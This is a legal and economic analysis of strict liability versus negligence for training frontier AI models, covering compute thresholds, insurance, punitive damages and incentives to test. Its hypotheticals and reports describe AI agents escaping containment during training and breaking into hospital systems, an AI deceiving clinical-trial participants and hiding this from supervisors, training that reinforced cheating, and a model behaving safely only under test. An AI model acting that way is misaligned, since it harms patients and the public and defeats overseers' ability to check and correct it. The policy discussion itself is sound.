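Leaving out a dangerous model does more harm than covering a safe one, and the harm falls on the people the model injures. They can still sue for negligence, but they might lose a claim that would have succeeded if the developer had used slightly more compute. They could even end up worse off than under existing law if a judge took the threshold to mean that the legislature considered smaller training runs safe, and became less willing to find one abnormally dangerous under the common law. A statute should say that it implies nothing about models below the threshold.

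### Two models on either side of the line

Suppose a statute makes developers strictly liable for physical injuries from models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In January, one company releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In May, a second company releases a model that scores the same on every test of hacking and of staying within instructions. Because the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the second company needed only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

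Each model then works as an agent for a customer who wants help with scheduling. Each breaks into a hospital's computers and disables the system that dispenses drugs, and the injured patients at each hospital lose $30 million. Nobody intended or expected this. The first company's patients have to prove that its training run crossed the threshold and that its model caused their injuries. The second company's patients have to prove that its model caused their injuries and that the company was careless. If they have a 40% chance of proving carelessness, the first company pays $30 million and the second pays $12 million on average. The second company's patients bear the other $18 million only because of four months of ordinary progress in training methods.

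If the second company had published its model's weights, users could remove the safeguards, making that model the more dangerous of the two, but the company would still be under the lighter rule.

How much this matters depends on how well negligence law works. If courts let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, as Ramakrishnan proposes, the second group's chance might rise to 80%. The company would then pay $24 million on average, and the threshold would be worth only $6 million to the patients. It matters most when the accident happened even though the developer took what a jury would accept as reasonable care, which is the situation strict liability for blasting was meant to cover.

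These costs suggest that a liability threshold should be fairly low. Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds suggests a higher one. The principle is sensible for duties that a company must perform whether or not its model is dangerous. It is less persuasive for a duty to pay that arises only after an injury, at least if the statute excludes ordinary accidents and does not force every covered developer to buy expensive insurance.

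### Capability thresholds

A legislature could instead cover models that can do specified dangerous things. This is closer to the real concern and would treat the two companies in the example alike. The main difficulty, which Ramakrishnan raised, is that dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, cannot be cleanly separated from useful ones.

Replacing the compute threshold with a test score would not solve this. If a statute covered models that scored above 85% on a hacking test, it would miss the filtered model in the earlier example, although a score of 80% hardly suggests that a model is safe. If the threshold were the ability to complete a five-hour task, GPT-5.3 Codex would fall below it with two million tokens and above it with ten million. The statute would have to specify the test, the token budget and the software around the model, and update all three as models became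 too capable for the test. Developers would also run most of the tests themselves.

Some of these difficulties disappear if the statute classifies the harm instead of the model. A judge would then decide whether the injury came from, say, an intrusion into a hospital or a water system, which is usually clear by the time of the lawsuit. The judge would not have to decide whether finding software flaws is a dangerous ability in general. Ramakrishnan's hard cases would still arise, since a model might play only a small part in an attack, but that is a question of causation, which the victim has to prove under any rule. Developers would have less certainty beforehand, because they would know which kinds of harm the statute covered but could not look up whether it covered their model.

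### Compute and capability together

Koessler and colleagues would use compute to select which models to test, then use the test results to decide what happens next. That saves a regulator from testing thousands of small models. But if a liability statute required both measures to be met, a victim would lose whenever the training run was too small or the model's abilities did not meet the definition. The ARCH Act has this gap for developers that have never made a large training run.

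It would be better to let either the compute threshold or a listed ability be enough for strict liability. A developer whose training run exceeded the threshold would be strictly liable for the listed harms, regardless of the model's abilities. Below the threshold, a victim could still obtain strict liability by proving that the model had one of the listed abilities at release or when the harm occurred, whichever came first. Most developers would know whether strict liability applied to them, and the harder dispute over abilities would arise only when a victim claimed that a model below the threshold had one of them.

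The EU's AI Act allows a provider to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the compute threshold, and it allows the European Commission to designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. A liability statute has less need for the first exception, because a developer would have difficulty showing that its model was harmless after it had contributed to a catastrophe.

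### Other measures and moving numbers

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the article that released OpenAI's data, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure that developers could use in setting safety standards. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better data and methods as well as more compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.

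Loss would be a particularly bad trigger for liability. Mowshowitz notes that it varies with the training data and with how text is divided into tokens, so one company's figure may not be comparable with another's. OpenAI measured its models' loss on private code, so an injured person could not repeat the measurement. Compute is a cruder measure, but a judge can apply the same threshold to every defendant.

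An agency could keep the compute threshold and change the number. The European Commission can do this without new legislation, and President Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. Heim and Koessler give more efficient training as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise one are better evidence that models above it are harmless, stronger defences, and the burden on the growing number of small companies that cross it.

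The growing number of companies covered is a weak reason to raise a liability threshold, because developers of harmless models would owe little in damages. But an agency could not simply lower the threshold in step with gains in training efficiency. If it halved a threshold of 10^26 FLOP every eight months, the threshold would fall to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in four years. A training run of that size costs about $1.1 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler use, so the rule would reach many start-ups and some universities. The agency would have to judge which abilities still threatened people at each level of compute, and so would be setting a capability threshold and translating it into FLOP.

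Finally, a legislature could drop the threshold and make any developer strictly liable for the listed harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that thresholds draw sharp lines through risks that mostly vary continuously. Dropping the threshold would avoid the arbitrary result in the two hospital cases. Most small developers would never pay anything, because their models would never cause such harm.

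Strict liability for all training would cover a student adjusting a small model on a laptop, which is neither rare nor especially risky. A compute threshold limits the rule to training that few organisations do, which helps a legislature defend declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. However, compute is a much better measure of how unusual a training run is than of how much harm the model could do.

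## What the rule would do to developers' choices

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it makes a company consider whether a risky activity is worth doing at all, while negligence mostly makes it consider how carefully to proceed. This argument works well only if the developer could pay for the harm its training run might cause, but the harms people fear most from AI would bankrupt almost any developer.

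### The decision to go ahead

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares how well the two rules lead people to reduce accident losses. Let x be what a company spends on care each time it carries out an activity, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. The expected cost to society each time is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes it. Under strict liability the company pays the whole sum, so it chooses x*. Under negligence it also chooses x* if courts set the standard of care there, because meeting the standard spares it from paying damages.

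Strict liability and negligence differ in how often they lead the company to act. Each time a careful company acts, it bears a cost of x* + p(x*)h under strict liability but only x* under negligence, because the victims bear the expected harm, p(x*)h. It will therefore act too often under negligence.

Suppose a developer expects a training run to earn $150 million after paying for every reasonable precaution. There is still a 5% chance of an accident that would do $4 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 million. The developer would train the model under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $50 million, so it would cancel the run or look for a safer way to do it.

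Courts could close this gap by asking whether the training run was worth its risk, but they seldom ask that about everyday activities. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts check whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that they do not ask whether the driver needed an SUV instead of a lighter car. He expects a court in an AI case to ask whether the developer used well-established safety methods, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

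Weil (2024) also argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability encourages safety research. A company that must pay for every accident saves money by finding new ways to prevent them, whereas one that can satisfy negligence law with established practices gains little in court by inventing better ones. This argument is strong in the case of AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

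The economic argument for strict liability does not fit the common law's test well, because the test requires an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the first requirement but rejects the second, which exempts hunting, construction and gas transmission however much harm they do. On his view, it would not matter if training became common. A compute threshold would then have to be justified as a way to identify dangerous training, which it does less well than identifying uncommon training.

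### Whether training can itself be negligent

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil draws too sharp a line between doing something too often and doing it carelessly. If a developer releases a model despite a large remaining risk, a lawyer can describe the decision either way. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. (She lost, because the risk was very small.)

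Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would risk punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

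He is probably right about release. If tests show that a model attacks other people's computers and the developer sells it anyway, few judges would stop a jury from finding the sale negligent. The decision to train is harder to challenge, because the model does not yet exist and the developer has only the record of earlier models to go on. A comment in the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan cites, also says that when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to manufacture a product, the court should weigh wider social concerns in deciding whether the company owed any duty. Training is the closest thing in AI to manufacture. To find it negligent, a jury would have to decide whether the world would have been better off without the model, including any medicines it might help discover, and many judges would not let a jury decide that.

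Most accidents during a run would not raise that question. The victim could point to weak containment or an ignored alarm and argue that the developer should have paused until it fixed the problem. The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan matters mainly when the containment was the best anyone knew how to build and an agent still got out. In that case, the victim would be compensated under strict liability but probably not under negligence.

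Strict liability for training adds little to the incentives of a developer that plans to release its model and already faces strict liability for release. Suppose the developer expects its model to cause $300 million of harm after release and $20 million through training, testing and theft. The release rule already makes it consider the $300 million before training, since there is little point in paying for a model it cannot afford to release. The training rule adds only the $20 million. It matters much more to a developer that plans to keep the model for its own research or use it to trade on the financial markets, because a release rule would cost that developer nothing.

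### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the developer, unlike in the cases so far, could not pay for the harm it might cause. The developer has $5 billion of assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and it can buy one of three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table show the expected costs under strict liability, including the cost of the regime.

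| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so a 1% risk has an expected cost of $50 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. It chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society.

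The developer also makes the wrong decision about whether to train, which strict liability was supposed to prevent. If the run would earn $500 million before these costs, the developer gains $440 million by going ahead with the basic regime, while society loses about $1.5 billion.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of escaping liability. His numbers only partly support this. If courts regard the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million the basic regime would cost it. But if courts demand the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would keep the basic one. The basic regime would also be cheaper if the developer saw more than a 40% chance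 that a jury would hold it liable despite its using the advanced regime.

In this example, the developer's wealth matters more than the choice of rule. Under strict liability, a developer with between $8 billion and $37.5 billion would choose the advanced regime, and one with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive one. Under negligence, with the comprehensive regime as the standard, the wealth above which a developer would choose that regime would fall only to $30 billion.

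Liability rules also affect companies' decisions in ways that a cost calculation misses. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that thorough testing may save the firm from ruin. Under strict liability, they lose that argument. He also worries that after a disaster, a developer facing a judgment it cannot pay might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Negligence reduces this danger somewhat, because the developer might still win the case and would not want to look reckless to the jury.

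### Insurance before training

Weil's 2024 article proposes that legislatures require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance or raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. Under a rule that applied to training, the developer would need insurance before the training run began. The insurer could not test the model, so it would have to judge the risk from the planned compute and the developer's security and earlier models.

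The insurance would not have to cover the whole loss. Suppose that, in Ramakrishnan's example, the law requires $40 billion of cover and limits liability to that amount, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The developer's total cost is then $410 million with the basic regime, $250 million with the advanced one and $240 million with the comprehensive one, so it chooses the comprehensive regime. This works only if the insurer can tell which regime the developer uses. If it charged the same premium for all of them, the developer would have no financial reason to pay for any of the regimes.

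Insurers might not sell such a policy. Cover of $40 billion is about two and a half times what US nuclear insurance and its common fund provide combined. The Future of Life Institute warns that a single failure of a frontier model could do more harm than any insurer could absorb. But the institute's ARCH Act doesn't require insurance, so the problem of insolvency remains largely unsolved.

Earlier expansions of liability also strained the insurance market. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in policy researcher Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the aftermath of American courts extending strict liability to products in the mid-twentieth century. Malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, some towns could not get insurance at all, and many vaccine makers closed or left the US market. New products are especially hard to insure because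 they have no accident record. But Ball is describing many lawsuits over ordinary injuries, and a rule limited to very large harms would produce few claims. The difficulty for insurers would be the potentially enormous size of any one claim.

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) considers how the availability of insurance should inform judgments about what AI liability is reasonable. Availability matters a great deal if insurance is compulsory, because when no insurer will offer the required cover, the requirement becomes a ban on training for any company that cannot self-insure. A legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly.

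Trout, whose proposal follows the nuclear model, expects insurers to pool their capacity because no single company could carry the risk. He sees this as an advantage because competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can copy, while a pool keeps the benefit. American nuclear insurers already send specialised engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry's own safety institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings the utility had ignored. A compulsory premium would also make overconfident developers pay a definite amount before any accident. Trout thinks this matters because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risk.

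Trout defends his cap on liability by arguing that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, only make them do less. But by Shavell's argument, developers sometimes should do less. With liability capped at $40 billion, a training run with the comprehensive regime costs the developer $240 million and society $400 million. A run worth $300 million would therefore go ahead even though it costs society more than it is worth.

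Weil rejects the nuclear model. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can write rules that would do the same for very capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of extreme losses. But they can bear that risk only up to the point of bankruptcy, whatever liability the statute imposes. In this example, capped liability backed by insurance gives better incentives than unlimited liability that the developer cannot pay. A legislature could also require insurance without capping liability, since the policy limit already protects the insurer. The developer's own assets would then remain at risk too.

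### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address uninsurable harm by making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

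Punitive damages suit a training rule fairly well, because after a minor escape during a run, a court could make the developer pay for the risk of the whole run before it released anything. But a court could award them only if someone had suffered a loss. The agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 did no reported damage, so nobody would have had a claim.

Weil acknowledges that punitive damages face large legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove, and courts dislike punitive awards that greatly exceed the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

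The size of the award would also be very uncertain. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator can revise a mistaken estimate more easily than a court can revise a judgment.

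The proposal also depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten systems with the same dangerous flaw caused a small accident first, a $2 billion award would cost developers an average of $200 million per flawed system, a tenth of the expected harm. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly if near misses are rare, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train a model not to break into outside systems during tests without changing what it would do when it had more to gain.

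### Benefits that developers are not paid for

A developer also does not collect all the benefits of its models. In the earlier example, the run would earn $150 million and cause $200 million of expected harm. If it also brought $100 million of benefits to people who paid nothing, such as scientists building on its results, society would gain from the run and strict liability would wrongly discourage it. If those benefits were only $20 million, society would lose, and a negligence rule would wrongly let the run go ahead. Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose models are likely to bring large unpaid benefits, as computers and the internet have, and regards this as a powerful objection to strict liability.

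In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) makes a related argument about platform technologies, on which much of the economy depends. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody holds an electricity company liable for what criminals do with its power. Ball thinks that making AI developers pay for every misuse would be like making them pay for the harms of civilisation. He points out that governments often regulate platform industries heavily instead.

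He objects mainly to liability for what customers do. He accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, just as an electricity company may be strictly liable when its badly maintained lines start a fire. His argument therefore gives little reason to oppose liability for harm during training and testing, but it does count against a training rule that also covers misuse after release.

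The standard reply is that the government should reward benefits directly. Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell as recommending strict liability together with subsidies. Weil agrees, and says that letting developers escape the cost of accidents is a badly targeted subsidy, since it helps a company most when its work is most dangerous. In the example, a $100 million subsidy for the benefits the developer isn't paid for would make the run worthwhile again under strict liability.

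Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such subsidies, and adds that a general subsidy would not correct a developer's smaller decisions, such as how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm would have a reason to make the model refuse too often, however much the government paid it to train models. Only a subsidy for giving particular kinds of answer would help, and no legislature is likely to create one.

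This rejoinder is much stronger against liability for everything a model does than against liability for training alone. A grant or tax credit can influence the single large decision to start a run. Problems like the one in the medicine example return if the trainer also has to pay for every later injury. A statute limited to catastrophes, or to harms such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, would not affect most ordinary answers. But developers would still have a reason to restrict help with finding software flaws, even though defenders need that help too.

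### Ways around a training rule

A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid a threshold of 10^26 by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, which would cut about 6% of the compute and very little of the model's ability. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to cut four-fifths, so it would probably accept the liability. The threshold would therefore mainly affect developers close to it. Similarly, some French companies stay at 49 employees because many legal duties begin at 50. Stopping early would do little for safety, especially if the developer spent the savings on technical improvements to the model that don't count toward the threshold.

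Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because models change so often. The ARCH Act's threshold already applies to the developer, so a company's first training run above the threshold would also bring its other frontier models under the Act. This gives a company that has never crossed the threshold a strong reason to avoid that first run.

Weil concedes that tort law alone cannot stop developers from moving abroad. If a statute covers injuries that occur in the state, regardless of where the model was trained, moving abroad mainly protects a company with no American assets. Such a company could ignore the judgment unless its own country's courts enforced it. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that it is practical.

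Training through an affiliate with few assets would leave victims unpaid and make accidents more likely. In Ramakrishnan's example, an affiliate with $100 million of assets would expect to lose $2 million with no safety regime and $11 million under the basic one, so it would buy no protection against a 2% chance of a $200 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance would help most in this situation, because the premium would depend on the risk rather than on the affiliate's assets.

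A company could also buy a trained model instead of training one. If the seller can pay damages, it will include the expected cost in its price, so the buyer still has a reason to prefer safer models. A seller that is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts can charge less. The rule would then shift business towards the developers it affects least. A legislature could respond by treating a company that brings such a model into the American market as if it had trained the model. European product liability law already makes importers liable for defective goods from outside the EU.

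### Testing and evidence

Developers may also study their own models less. Ramakrishnan argues that any threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from investigating risks, because the results may help a plaintiff. Strict liability makes part of this problem worse. When fault no longer matters, a company's best defence is often that nobody can prove its model caused the harm, so evidence of causation becomes more damaging.

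Suppose a test costs $1 million and reveals a flaw. Fixing the flaw would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%, but the test records would raise the victims' chance of proving causation from 40% to 80%. The developer expects to pay $4 million in damages whether or not it tests, so it saves $1 million by not testing. Society would be better off with the test, which would reduce the total expected cost of accidents and testing from $10 million to $6 million.

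Under negligence, skipping an obvious test is evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about posting a model's weights. A victim can often trace an attack made through a developer's own service, because the service keeps logs, but may be unable to show which downloaded model an attacker used. Both strict liability and negligence therefore reward posting the weights, which is the riskier way to release a model. Under negligence, a developer that does so without a good reason at least risks being held liable for that choice.

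The problem would be particularly serious under a statute that covered harm "caused by training". OpenAI's published finding that training had reinforced cheating would be the evidence Hugging Face needed, and another company's lawyers might advise against looking for similar evidence.

Strict liability could also leave the public knowing less about what went wrong inside a company, because victims would no longer have to prove negligence by finding internal warnings and rushed decisions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI hurried the model to market over the objections of its own safety researchers. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making every victim prove fault, since it would be unfair to make people with good claims carry that burden for the public's benefit. Even under strict liability,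 victims would often look for such evidence, because it can increase the damages.

A duty to keep records would remove much of the incentive not to test. In the example above, suppose the law required logs that gave victims an 80% chance of proving causation whether or not the developer ran the test. Not testing would then cost the developer $8 million and testing $5 million, so it would test. The logs would need to show what agents did outside the company's systems during training and evaluation, and a court could presume causation if the developer had lost them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs support from regulators or independent experts with the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. The audits that Illinois now requires are a start, though an auditor of safety practices may not notice that a developer skipped a test.
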